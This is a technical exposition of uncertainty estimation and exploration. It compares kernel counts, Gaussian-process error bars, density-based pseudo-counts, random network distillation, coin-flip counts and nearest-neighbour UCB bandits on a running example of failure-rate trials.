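The kernel count at 0.5 was 120 with a bandwidth of 0.25, but the Gaussian process with that length-scale gives the trials the weight of only 50 direct observations. Its prior allows the failure rate to vary within 0.25 of the query, so trials at that distance are less informative than their kernel weights suggest. A longer length-scale makes every error bar in the table narrower, but the data near 0.5 and 2 cannot confirm that it is right at 3. A wrongly chosen length-scale is a common cause of overly narrow error bars.

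### Where the resemblance ends

Now suppose that all $n$ observations are at one input and the query is somewhere else. If the correlation between the function's values at the two places is $\rho$, the posterior variance at the query is

$$\sigma^2 = k_0\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{n}{n + s^2/k_0}\right)$$

As $n$ grows, this falls towards $k_0(1-\rho^2)$. For the squared-exponential kernel, $\rho = e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$ at a distance of one length-scale, so 63% of the prior variance remains even with unlimited sampling. We would then know the function's value at the sampled input exactly, but its value one length-scale away could still be quite different.

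The kernel smoother's noise term has no such floor. For 10,000 samples one bandwidth from the query, the kernel count is about 6,065 and the noise term $s/\sqrt{C}$ is about 0.013 times the noise level. In the Gaussian process with $s^2 = k_0$, as in the trials, the same samples count as just under 0.6 of one direct observation. The smoother's noise term is correctly small, since the average of 10,000 outcomes is very precise. But that average estimates the function's value where the samples lie, not at the query, which is why the smoother has a bias term.

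The kernel count also ignores how the samples are arranged. If we put 5,000 of them one bandwidth to the left of the query and 5,000 one bandwidth to the right, the count is still 6,065. In the Gaussian process, sampling both sides without limit leaves 35% of the prior variance, compared with 63% for one side, because a smooth function can vary less between two known values than beyond one. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same contrast with data from a sine curve. The uncertainty peaks at the midpoint of a gap in the data and falls on the other side, but outside the data it rises with distance until it covers the whole range of the outputs.

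A result for a nearest-neighbour version of the Gaussian process shows the count and the distance side by side. An exact Gaussian process is slow on large datasets because the time needed grows with $n^3$, so this version uses only the $m$ nearest examples for each query. Stephenson, Allison and Pyzer-Knapp (2024), in *Further Understanding of a Local Gaussian Process Approximation*, bound its mean squared error in predicting a new outcome. Apart from smaller corrections, their bound is at most

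$$s^2 + \frac{s^2}{m + s^2/k_0} + 2\bar\epsilon$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the average of $k_0 - k(x, x_i)$ over the neighbours. The leading $s^2$ is the noise in the new outcome itself. The middle term is the count formula, with $m$ in place of $n$. The last term is the squared difference that the prior leads us to expect, on average, between the function's value at a neighbour and its value at the query. It is the counterpart of the bias term, except that the Lipschitz bound covers the worst case and this one covers an average over the functions that the kernel makes plausible.

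The bound holds when the model's kernel and noise level match the process that generated the data. Stephenson and colleagues also extend their analysis to mismatched kernels, and they cite earlier work in which the choice of kernel mattered less as the dataset grew. However, their convergence results apply to queries from regions where training inputs occur, where the neighbours get closer as data are added. The neighbours of input 3 never get closer, so the choice of kernel matters just as much there however large the dataset is.

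### When the standard deviation bounds the error

A posterior variance describes how much the function varies across everything the prior allows, given the data. The true failure rate is one fixed function, and it may be an unusual one under the prior. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, give conditions under which some multiple of the standard deviation still bounds the error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at all inputs at once,

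$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x), \qquad \beta = B + \sqrt{\ln\det(K + I) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

This is the form the result takes if we subtract the prior mean and rescale the outcomes so that the noise level and the prior standard deviation are both 1. The determinant grows as the data become more informative. $B$ is an upper limit on the function's norm, a measure of its size and roughness that depends on the kernel.

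In the trials with length-scale 0.25, the logarithm of the determinant is about 17, and 95% confidence adds 6, so the square root of their sum is 4.8. If the failure rate is near 1%, its distance from the prior mean of 1/2 alone requires $B$ to be about 1 or more. The multiplier is then at least 5.8, and the error bar at 0.5 widens from 7 points to about 40. At 2 and 3 the bound exceeds 100 points, so it rules out no failure rate. Fiedler and colleagues designed their bound to be less conservative than earlier ones, and it was often tight enough to use in their own numerical examples. They report that engineers who use Gaussian processes to control machines often replace $\beta$ with a smaller, hand-picked constant, which loses the guarantee.

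The assumption about $B$ has the same role as the Lipschitz constant. A function whose norm is at most $B$ stays within $B\sqrt{k_0}$ of the prior mean, even far from all data, so choosing $B$ already limits how large the error at input 3 can be. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable $B$ can be difficult to find, and suggest taking it from domain knowledge. Their result also requires the correct kernel to be known in advance, so it does not directly cover a length-scale fitted to the data.

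### What each method reports as the input recedes

The following table compares the methods at inputs 3 and 10, using the 204 trials. The kernel count uses bandwidth 0.25 and the Gaussian process uses length-scale 1. The linear kernel, $k(x,x') = k_0(1 + xx')$, describes a straight line whose intercept and slope each have a prior standard deviation of 1/2.

| | Input 3 | Input 10 | As the input recedes further |
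|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate from the 10 nearest neighbours | 0% | 0% | Stays fixed |
| Distance to the tenth neighbour | 2.03 | 9.03 | Grows without limit |
| Kernel count $C$ | 0.0013 | about 10⁻²²² | Goes to zero |
| Bonus $1/\sqrt{C}$ | 27 | about 10¹¹¹ | Diverges |
| Bonus $1/\sqrt{1 + C}$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | Levels off at 1 |
| Standard deviation, squared-exponential kernel (points) | 41 | 50 | Returns to the prior's 50 |
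| Standard deviation, linear kernel (points) | 24 | 92 | Grows in proportion to distance |

The neighbours' vote is the only row that gives no warning. The raw kernel count has the opposite problem, because its bonus is far larger at 10 than at 3, although we know almost nothing about the failure rate at either input. Adding a constant to the count caps the bonus, but the constant alone then determines the error bar wherever there are no data.

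The squared-exponential kernel is stationary, meaning it depends only on the distance between two inputs. A Gaussian process with such a kernel returns to its prior far from the data, so both the prior mean and the prior uncertainty matter there. In this example, the prediction at 10 is 50%, give or take 50 points, which reasonably expresses ignorance about a failure rate. Many users set the prior mean to zero for convenience. The process would then predict a 0% failure rate at 10, and anyone who looked only at the mean would conclude that the action was safe.

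With the linear kernel, the variance grows quadratically because an error in the slope shifts the prediction more the farther out we follow the line. At input 3, though, the error bar is only 24 points, little more than half that of the stationary process, because all 204 trials help to fix the slope. It exceeds 50 points only beyond about 5.7. The narrow bar at 3 is justified if the failure rate really is a straight line. In the imagined world where the rate stays at 1% up to input 2 and then climbs to 90%, the line's prediction is off by several times the error bar.

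*Regression* points out that a linear model's uncertainty grows with the magnitude of the input. Magnitude is not quite the same as distance from the data. If we leave out the intercept and use $k(x,x') = k_0xx'$, every line passes through the origin and the variance at $x = 0$ is zero, even if there is no data nearby.

### Can data on an interval give certainty outside it?

For the squared-exponential kernel there is a surprising exception to the rule that uncertainty returns far from the data. Vazquez and Bect (2009), in *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions*, prove that if noise-free observations fill an interval ever more densely, the posterior variance goes to zero at every input on the whole line. The interval can be as short as we like. (Kriging is the name for Gaussian-process prediction in geostatistics.)

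Their proof treats the posterior variance at $x$ as a squared distance, in a space of functions, from the kernel function centred at $x$ to the set of linear combinations of the kernel functions centred at the data. If some distance remained after infinitely many observations, the space would contain a nonzero function that equals zero at every data point. That function is continuous, so it would equal zero throughout the interval. But functions in this space are so smooth that any function equal to zero on an interval must be zero everywhere. No such nonzero function exists, so the remaining distance must be zero.

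We can see the mechanism by asking what derivatives tell us. Exact values on an interval, however short, determine the function's slope, its curvature and all its higher derivatives at any point inside. For the squared-exponential kernel, each known derivative removes part of the variance elsewhere. If we know the value and the first $p$ derivatives at one point, the share of the prior variance left at a distance of $t$ length-scales is

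$$e^{-t^2}\sum_{j=p+1}^{\infty}\frac{t^{2j}}{j!}$$

One length-scale from the observed point, knowing only the function's value there leaves 63% of the prior variance, as we saw above. Adding the slope reduces this to 26%, the second derivative to 8% and the third to 2%. At three length-scales, we need the value and 17 derivatives to get below 1%. With all the derivatives, no variance remains at any distance, much as a Taylor series can determine a function far from its expansion point.

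Noise slows this down greatly, because estimating high derivatives takes enormous amounts of noisy data. With a length-scale of 1, the 200 trials between 0 and 1 alone would leave 54% of the prior variance at input 2 and 97% at input 3. The theorem therefore matters mainly for data with almost no noise, such as the results of computer simulations.

Vazquez and Bect show that for a large class of rougher kernels, including the popular Matérn family, the variance at a point goes to zero only if the data come arbitrarily close to that point. Functions in these kernels' spaces can have a local bump that is zero at every observation and nonzero at the query, so distant data can never rule it out. *Properties and comparison of some Kriging sub-model aggregation methods* (2017) uses a stronger form of this property: if no data lie within a given distance of the query, the variance stays above a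 fixed positive value however many observations we collect elsewhere. We can calculate this lower bound exactly for the exponential kernel $k_0e^{-|x-x'|/\ell}$, the roughest common member of the Matérn family. With $\ell = 1$, knowing the function exactly at every input up to 2 would leave 86% of the prior variance at input 3, whereas with the squared-exponential kernel it would leave none.

This false certainty can mislead a search for a function's maximum. The expected improvement method always samples next where the Gaussian process predicts the largest average gain over the best value so far. *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement* (2011) constructs, for any squared-exponential kernel, an infinitely differentiable function on which this search, started at a particular point, never converges to the maximum. The construction changes the function only where the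 search never samples. The paper notes that the practical interpretation of this result needs caveats, but recommends rough kernels such as the Matérn family for general use.

Grogan and colleagues ran a test on low-noise data, training several models to imitate a formula that fluid simulations use to represent turbulence. Their exact Gaussian process used a squared-exponential kernel with no noise. On inputs like the training data, its typical error was about 20 times smaller than that of an ensemble of 40 neural networks. On inputs outside the training range, the two were similarly accurate, but the ensemble's error bars described its errors better in both test cases, as measured by the probability each model gave to the true values. A very accurate Gaussian process can therefore have worse error bars than a simple alternative when it extrapolates, though the comparison does not isolate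 the kernel as the cause.

### Should uncertainty always rise with distance?

Uncertainty should not always rise far from the data, although we have so far treated any other behaviour as a defect. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives this thought experiment. Suppose we have records of electronic components at temperatures between 10 and 120 °C, and every component above 100 °C failed. A component at 500 °C is far from all the data, but we can be rather certain that it will fail.

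A Gaussian process with a stationary kernel and a prior mean of 1/2 would give a 50% failure rate at 500 °C if its length-scale were a few tens of degrees. The ten nearest neighbours would all be failures, so their vote would give the right answer, but by the same mechanism that made it untrustworthy at input 3. We are confident of failure at 500 °C because we know that heat damages electronics and that more heat does not repair them. Heiss and colleagues say that we should expect high epistemic uncertainty far from the data only when we lack such strong prior knowledge.

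Heiss and colleagues then remove the knowledge about electronics and consider an unspecified dataset in which label A becomes increasingly common as inputs move in one direction. A new input lies exceptionally far in that direction, so it is an extreme but typical member of class A. A is the best guess because trends often continue, but they sometimes break, so the uncertainty should be higher than in a region full of labelled examples. For an input equally far away at a right angle to the trend, we have no such reason to favour a label, and they argue that its uncertainty should usually be higher still.

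The posterior variance of a Gaussian process with a fixed stationary kernel does not reflect this difference if the data are spread equally in both directions, because the trend exists only in the labels and the variance does not depend on them. Distances and kernel counts have the same limitation. To treat the two directions differently, a method has to include the trend in its model of the function, for example through a prior mean or a linear term in the kernel.

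Including the trend can also make a model too certain far from the data. Suppose we fit several logistic regressions, in which the log-odds of a label change linearly with the input. Along the trend, each model's probability for A approaches 1, so their disagreement about the probability disappears and the ensemble becomes completely certain. But the slopes differ slightly from model to model, so their disagreement about the log-odds keeps growing. JUCAL, Heiss and colleagues' method, multiplies these differences by a constant before converting the log-odds back to probabilities. If the constant is large enough, the epistemic uncertainty rises with distance along the trend instead of vanishing. They fit the constant on held-out data, so they can check it only at the distances those data cover.

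For the 204 trials, none of this justifies more confidence at input 3. The two failures show no trend, and we have no knowledge about the action that could serve the same purpose as the physics of overheating.

An unfamiliar input does not have to make every answer equally likely. Suppose a classifier trained only on the digits 0 to 9 is given the letter B. The input is out-of-distribution, and none of the available answers is correct. But a B looks a lot like an 8 and nothing like a 2. The classifier's answer could be right only if the picture were actually a badly written digit, and in that case 8 would be by far the best guess. Giving each digit a probability of 10% would discard this information. A better response is to keep most of the probability on 8 and report separately that the picture resembles few of the training examples, so that whoever uses the prediction can decide whether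 the picture shows a digit.

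## How does a density model yield a pseudo-count?

The kernel count needs a kernel that compares two inputs directly, and a good one is hard to choose for inputs such as images. A pseudo-count instead uses a density model, which learns from past inputs and gives a probability for each possible input. We infer the count for an input from how much its probability rises after one more observation of it.

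Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced pseudo-counts for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. When rewards are rare, the agent seldom finds any by acting at random, so researchers add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In a small maze, the agent can count its visits to each square and shrink the bonus as the count grows. But in a video game, almost every screen differs from all earlier ones by at least one pixel, so nearly every true count is zero.

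### Two equations with two unknowns

Let $\rho$ be the model's probability for an input $x$ now, and $\rho'$ its probability for $x$ after one more observation of $x$. If the model simply counted, with $N$ visits to $x$ among $n$ observations, we would have

$$\rho = \frac{N}{n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{N+1}{n+1}$$

Bellemare and colleagues require both equations to hold for any density model and solve them for $N$ and $n$. Putting $N = \rho n$ into the second equation gives $\rho'(n+1) = \rho n + 1$, so

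$$n = \frac{1-\rho'}{\rho'-\rho}, \qquad N = \rho n = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

Suppose the model estimates probabilities by counting, and $x$ has occurred twice in 100 observations. Then $\rho = 0.02$ and $\rho' = 3/101$, or about 0.0297. The formula recovers $n = 100$ and $N = 2$.

Now suppose $x$ has never occurred, but the model has learned from similar inputs and gives it a probability of 0.001, which rises to 0.002 after the first observation. The pseudo-count before that observation was

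$$N = \frac{0.001 \times 0.998}{0.001} = 0.998$$

The model therefore credits $x$ with about one visit, although the true count is zero.

The formula only makes sense if the density model is learning-positive, meaning that observing an input never lowers its probability. If $\rho$ were 0.02 and $\rho'$ were 0.019, the pseudo-count would be about −20. If the probability did not change, the pseudo-count would be infinite.

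### Prediction gain and the bonus

The prediction gain is the rise in the logarithm of the probability, $PG = \log\rho' - \log\rho$. Dividing the top and bottom of the pseudo-count formula by $\rho$ gives

$$N = \frac{1-\rho'}{e^{PG}-1} \approx \frac{1}{e^{PG}-1}$$

The approximation is good when $\rho'$ is small, as it is for any single screen of a game. The count is about 1 if the probability doubles and about 100 if it rises by 1%.

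The exploration bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so it shrinks at the same rate as the noise term. Bellemare and colleagues used $0.05/\sqrt{N+0.01}$, which is 0.5 when the pseudo-count $N$ is 0 and about 0.05 when it is 1. They prove that the prediction gain is at most $1/N$, so a bonus equal to it would shrink faster than the noise term. They cite Kolter and Ng's proof that no bonus limited to a constant times $1/N$ can guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

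### The count depends on what the model treats as similar

For the 204 trials, a kernel density model gives a pseudo-count close to the kernel count $C$. Divide the line into narrow cells so that each has a probability. That probability is proportional to $C/n$ before an extra trial at $x$ and to $(C+1)/(n+1)$ after it, which gives

$$N \approx C\,\frac{n+1}{n-C}$$

When $C$ is a small share of $n$, this is nearly $C$. A cruder density model, which fits a single bell curve with mean 0.53 and standard deviation 0.35 to all the trials, gives very different pseudo-counts.

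| Density model | Input 0.5 | Input 1.5 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, bandwidth 0.1 | 67 | 0.00003 | 4.1 | about 8 × 10⁻²² |
| Single bell curve | 410 | 7 | 1 | 0.01 |

The bell curve gives input 1.5 a pseudo-count of 7, although nobody has tried the action there, and input 2 a pseudo-count of 1, although four trials took place there. The curve falls steadily from its centre, so it cannot represent a gap followed by a small cluster. At 0.5 the pseudo-count is twice the total number of trials, because one more trial near the peak barely changes the curve. Apart from the narrow-cell approximation, all these numbers satisfy the two equations, so satisfying them does not protect against a poor density model.

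Bellemare and colleagues tested their density model, CTS, on the game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. CTS predicts each pixel from neighbouring pixels, based on how often similar patterns occurred before. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in proportion to the true number of crossings, even though the cars were in different positions each time. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, which by the end were 1,285 for the far side and about 140,000 for the starting position. The ratio between the two pseudo-counts also differed from the ratio between the true counts. The bonus therefore ranked the two situations correctly, but its size was not a calibrated error bar.

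### Neural density models

*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) replaced CTS with a small version of PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Multiplying these predictions gives a probability for the whole screen. An agent using PixelCNN reached a higher maximum score than one using CTS in 52 of 57 Atari games.

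Neural networks do not naturally meet the conditions for pseudo-counts. A training step can overshoot and lower the probability of the screen it is training on, which makes the prediction gain negative. The gain also has to fall roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training steps so far, for the count to grow in line with true visits, but PixelCNN trained best with a constant step size. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore replaced negative gains with zero and multiplied the rest by $0.1/\sqrt{n}$. After a million steps, a screen whose probability doubles has a pseudo-count of about 14,000 under this rule, compared with 1 under the original formula. They chose the rule because it produced the best exploration in hard games, so the result is better read as a tuned bonus than as an estimate of how many similar screens the agent has seen.

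### Random network distillation

A novelty signal can be computed without probabilities. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) use a neural network with fixed random weights and train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce its outputs on the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the predictor's squared error. It tends to be small on screens like those in the training data and larger on unfamiliar ones.

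Earlier methods used the error in predicting the next screen as the bonus, which led to the "noisy TV" problem. An agent can never learn to predict random static on a television, so the bonus never fades and the agent may never leave. The fixed random network removes this source of error because it always gives the same output for the same screen.

Burda and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits by training the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit. The error on new examples of that digit fell as its share of the training data grew. But the error has no natural unit, and the method doesn't determine how fast it should fall with each visit. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses this with a two-part bonus. One part declines with visits, like a pseudo-count bonus, and the other reflects how far the predictor still is from its best version.

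*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for infinitely wide networks, the expected squared error equals the variance among the predictions of separately trained networks, up to a constant factor. With a specially constructed target network, the errors instead match the posterior uncertainty of a Gaussian process. In that case the novelty signal is a variance of the kind discussed in the previous section. The proof assumes that the networks' features stay fixed during training, which is not true of the finite networks people use.

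### Counting with coin flips

Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a count from random labels. Each time the agent visits an input, they flip a fair coin and record $+1$ or $-1$ as the label. They then train a network to predict the label from the input. Since the labels are random, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the labels recorded for that input.

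We can estimate the count from the square of this average. The average of $n$ independent flips has mean zero and variance $1/n$, so its expected square is $1/n$. For the four trials at input 2, the average is $\pm1$ with probability 1/8, $\pm1/2$ with probability 1/2, and 0 otherwise, so the expected square is $1/8 + 1/2 \times 1/4 = 1/4$. A single coin gives a very noisy estimate, so the network predicts many coins and we average the squares. The square root of the result is the bonus $1/\sqrt{N}$.

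The method needs no probabilities and works with any network and the usual training procedures. In simple visual environments, Lobel and colleagues recovered the true counts where the other bonus methods they tested failed. However, the network's output tends to be close to zero far from the training data, so a completely unfamiliar input would get an enormous count and no bonus, as if it had been thoroughly explored. To prevent this, they add the output of a fixed random network, scaled so that its square averages 1. New inputs then start with a pseudo-count of about 1.

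Researchers have recently applied coin-flip counts to language models. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) computes them from a model's internal features for a prompt and its response, and *Count Counts* (2025) uses them to reward exploration in reasoning. In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply them to tree search, which tries many partial solutions to a problem and favours those it has seldom visited. Ordinary search counts each wording separately, so it treats a rewording of a well-explored idea as new. In one example, two partial solutions made the same substitution in different words, and the coin-flip counts gave them similar values. Changing only the counts used in the search, with the trained models kept fixed, raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.8 percentage points for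 one model and 2.7 for another.

### Comparisons of exploration bonuses

Most of these methods became known through Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must pass through rooms full of traps to earn occasional rewards. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and Burda and colleagues' best agent often found 22. These agents used different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from the bonus.

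In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) gave every method the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and 200 million frames of play, with five runs each. They compared pseudo-counts from CTS and PixelCNN, random network distillation, a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen's features, and a method that adds noise to the network's weights. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, which usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one. They tuned the bonus methods on Montezuma's Revenge alone.

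On that game the baseline did poorly, while every other method consistently reached 2,500 points. CTS, the oldest of the bonuses, reached about 5,000 and matched the newer ones. On the other hard games the bonuses were generally no better than the baseline, and the baseline was clearly better on Gravitar. On a set of mostly easy games, pseudo-counts did worse than the baseline on all but one. Ali Taïga and colleagues note that they left out some techniques that were critical to the original results of random network distillation. The original work also used nearly ten times as many frames, so the comparison does not show how well the method can do with long training.

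How well a count bonus works can depend heavily on the form of the input. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) later tested four kinds of bonus in small grid worlds with doors, keys and rooms. When the agent received a compact description of the nearby squares, it learned fastest with a plain visit count in every environment. When it received colour images of the same squares, they had to group similar images with a hashing scheme before counting, and performance fell sharply in most environments. A bonus for varied actions, which needs no measure of similarity between images, performed better.

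A count-based bonus can also reward variety that teaches the agent nothing. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) raises this concern about noisy environments and proposes rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions instead. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove that this happens in one example. Their agent chooses once between inspecting a machine, which reveals whether its alarm will ever ring, and playing with a display that shows random digits and colours. The density model starts each of the four possible observations with one imaginary visit, so the pseudo-count is the true count plus one. Over any horizon of at least 64 steps, every strategy that maximises the total bonus skips the inspection, because the display produces more varied observations.

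### A linear bandit where the count misleads

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that a density-based bonus can fail to track uncertainty about the reward even if the density is exactly right. Their example is a linear bandit, where we repeatedly choose an input $x$ and receive a reward $x^\top\theta$ plus noise. The vector $\theta$ is unknown, but once we learn it, we know the expected reward for every input.

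In two dimensions, let the noise variance and the prior variance of each component of $\theta$ be 1. After observing inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the variance of the expected reward at $x$ is

$$x^\top\left(I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top\right)^{-1}x$$

Suppose we have tried only the input $(1, 0)$, 100 times. The sum adds 100 to the first diagonal entry of the matrix, so the variance at $(a, b)$ is $a^2/101 + b^2$. The table compares its square root with the bonus $1/\sqrt{1+C}$, where $C$ is a Gaussian kernel count with bandwidth 0.5.

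| Input | Kernel count $C$ | Bonus $1/\sqrt{1+C}$ | Standard deviation of the expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $(-1, 0)$ | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 1.8 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

At $(-1, 0)$ the expected reward is the negative of the one we have measured 100 times, so there is almost nothing left to learn. Yet this input has the largest bonus because it is farthest from the data. At $(0, 1)$ we know nothing about the reward, but the bonus is smaller. This mismatch leads to unnecessary measurements, and their number grows quickly with dimension. Osband and colleagues estimate that covering a $d$-dimensional space to within a distance $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^d$ measurements, whereas a method that uses the linear structure needs about $d$. With ten dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, covering the space takes ten billion measurements and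 the linear method takes ten, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The objection fails if each input has its own independent reward. We can write this case as a linear bandit in which input $i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The matrix is then diagonal, and the standard deviation at an input tried $n_i$ times is $1/\sqrt{1+n_i}$, which is a count-based bonus. Osband and colleagues accept more generally that density bonuses can work well when the similarity implied by the density model suits the task.

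This argument is also much weaker for coin-flip counts, because these depend on how the network generalises. Suppose the network is linear, and stack the visited inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$. If the inputs span the space, the expected squared prediction at $x$ is $x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x$, which is the variance formula above without the prior. A linear coin-flip network would therefore treat $(-1, 0)$ as familiar after 100 visits to $(1, 0)$, which is correct if the reward is linear in the same features.

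If the reward is not linear, the low uncertainty at $(-1, 0)$ is a mistake and the large count-based bonus is appropriate. The straight-line model's narrow error bar at input 3 could be wrong for the same reason.

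## How does optimism use these error bars to explore in bandits?

In a bandit problem, we repeatedly choose among actions with unknown average rewards and see only the reward of the action we take. In a contextual bandit, each round starts with an input, called the context, which can affect which action is best. In a sequential clinical trial, for example, a doctor sees a patient's scan before choosing a treatment, and never learns how the other treatments would have worked. Regret is the total reward lost over all rounds compared with always taking the best action for each context.

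An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate can go wrong permanently. If an action's first few outcomes are unlucky, the agent stops taking it and collects no data that could correct the estimate. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms avoid this by adding the error bar $w_a(x)$ to the estimate $\hat f_a(x)$ of each action's average reward:

$$U_a(x) = \hat f_a(x) + w_a(x)$$

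The agent takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound $U_a$, a rule called optimism. An action can have the highest bound because its estimate is high or because its error bar is wide. Pseudo-count bonuses serve the same purpose as $w_a$, but the bandit algorithms in this section have proofs that their error bars are wide enough.

### Why a valid upper bound limits regret

Suppose every error bar holds, so that each true average $f_a$ lies within $w_a$ of its estimate. Let $a^*$ be the best action in this context and $a$ the one the agent takes. Then

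$$f_{a^*} \le U_{a^*} \le U_a \le f_a + 2w_a$$

The best action's true average is below its upper bound, and the agent took $a$ because the upper bound of $a$ was at least as high. That bound exceeds $f_a$ by at most $2w_a$, because the estimate can be too high by up to $w_a$ and the rule adds another $w_a$. The agent therefore loses at most twice the error bar of the action it took in that round. It can lose a lot of reward only while that error bar is wide, and each mistake adds an observation that narrows it.

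With one context and an error bar of $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ trials of an action, an optimistic agent can choose an action whose average reward is $\Delta$ below the best only while $2/\sqrt{N} \ge \Delta$, or for about $4/\Delta^2$ trials. Each mistake loses $\Delta$, so the total loss is at most about $4/\Delta$. With a gap of 0.4, the agent makes at most about 25 mistakes and loses 10 units of reward. With a gap of 0.01, it can make 40,000 mistakes and lose 400 units, but only if there are that many rounds. The loss over $T$ rounds also cannot exceed $T\Delta$, so with two actions the worst gap is about $2/\sqrt{T}$ and the total loss, or regret, is at most about $2\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds, that is 2,000 units, or 0.002 per round, though an average this low can still include rare, severe failures.

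The argument depends most on the upper bound of the best action. Error bars that are too wide lead the agent to waste some trials on poor actions, but if the best action's upper bound is too low, the agent may abandon that action for good.

### k-nearest-neighbour UCB

When contexts vary, the agent rarely sees the same one twice, so it has to borrow outcomes from similar contexts. The bandit algorithm of Reeve and colleagues does this with the noise and bias terms of the nearest-neighbour error bar. In round $t$, the upper bound for action $a$ at context $x$ is

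$$\hat f_a(x) + \sqrt{\frac{\theta \log t}{N}} + \varphi(t)\, r$$

The agent took action $a$ in $N$ of the $k$ past rounds with the most similar contexts, and $\hat f_a$ is the average reward in those $N$ rounds. The $k$-th most similar context is at distance $r$. For each action, the algorithm chooses the $k$ that minimises this error bar, because a fixed formula for the best $k$ would need the total number of rounds and the intrinsic dimension of the contexts, which the agent usually doesn't know.

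The factor $\log t$ slowly widens the noise term so that the error bars fail less often as $t$ grows. Roughly, the noise exceeds this term with probability $t^{-\theta/2}$ for each value of $k$. There are up to $t$ values of $k$, so the probability of a failure in round $t$ is at most about $t \times t^{-\theta/2}$. The sum of this bound over all rounds is finite if $\theta > 4$, the condition in Reeve and colleagues' theorem.

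The function $\varphi(t)$ stands in for the Lipschitz constant $L$. A slowly growing function such as $\log t$ eventually exceeds any $L$. Until then the error bars may be too narrow, and the theorem allows for the largest possible loss in every round. With $\varphi(t) = \log t$ and $L = 10$, this phase lasts about 22,000 rounds. Domingues and colleagues considered the same approach for their algorithm but expected it to perform worse in practice, so they assume the agent knows the Lipschitz constants.

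The theorem has four main assumptions. The average reward of each action is Lipschitz in the context, and the noise has light tails. As in Kpotufe's bound, the probability of a small ball around any possible context shrinks no faster than a power of its radius, here $r^d$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. Finally, near-ties are rare. The probability that the gap between the best action and the next best is positive but smaller than $\delta$ is at most a constant times $\delta^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is called the margin parameter. For example, if two actions have average rewards $x$ and $-x$ in context $x$, and the contexts are spread evenly around zero, the gap is $2|x|$ and $\alpha$ is 1.

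Up to logarithmic factors, the expected regret over $T$ rounds is then at most of order

$$T^{\,1-\frac{\alpha+1}{d+2}}$$

as long as the fraction is no larger than 1. We can see where the exponent comes from by balancing noise against bias. About $Tr^d$ rounds have contexts within $r$ of a typical query, so the noise is about $1/\sqrt{Tr^d}$ and the bias about $r$. The two are equal at $r = T^{-1/(d+2)}$, and the agent cannot reliably distinguish actions whose gap is smaller than this. Such gaps occur in a share $r^\alpha$ of rounds and cost at most $r$ each time, so they add $T r^{\alpha+1}$ to the regret, which is the rate in the theorem.

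With $d = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the regret grows as $T^{1/3}$, slower than the $\sqrt{T}$ above, because that calculation used the worst possible gap and gaps that small are rare here. With $d = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$, it grows as $T^{5/6}$, so ten times as many rounds reduce the average regret per round by only about a third.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Reeve and colleagues also propose a tighter version. Its estimate and noise term together never exceed 1, which the formula above doesn't ensure. It usually had lower regret on artificial data, although its regret guarantee has the same order.

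### One round at input 2

Suppose an agent can choose between action A, the action in the 204 trials, and another action, B. At input 2, A has succeeded in all four of its trials. The agent has tried B 400 times, always at input 2, and it succeeded 360 times. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. If the next context is input 2, which action does the agent take?

With $\theta\log t = 1$ and $\varphi(t) = 1$ for simplicity, B's error bar is $1/\sqrt{400}$, or 5 percentage points, so its upper bound is 95%. (The theorem's constants, adjusted for outcomes between 0 and 1, would make the noise terms about 2.5 times as wide.) For A, it is again best to stop at the four trials at input 2, because the next one is a full unit away.

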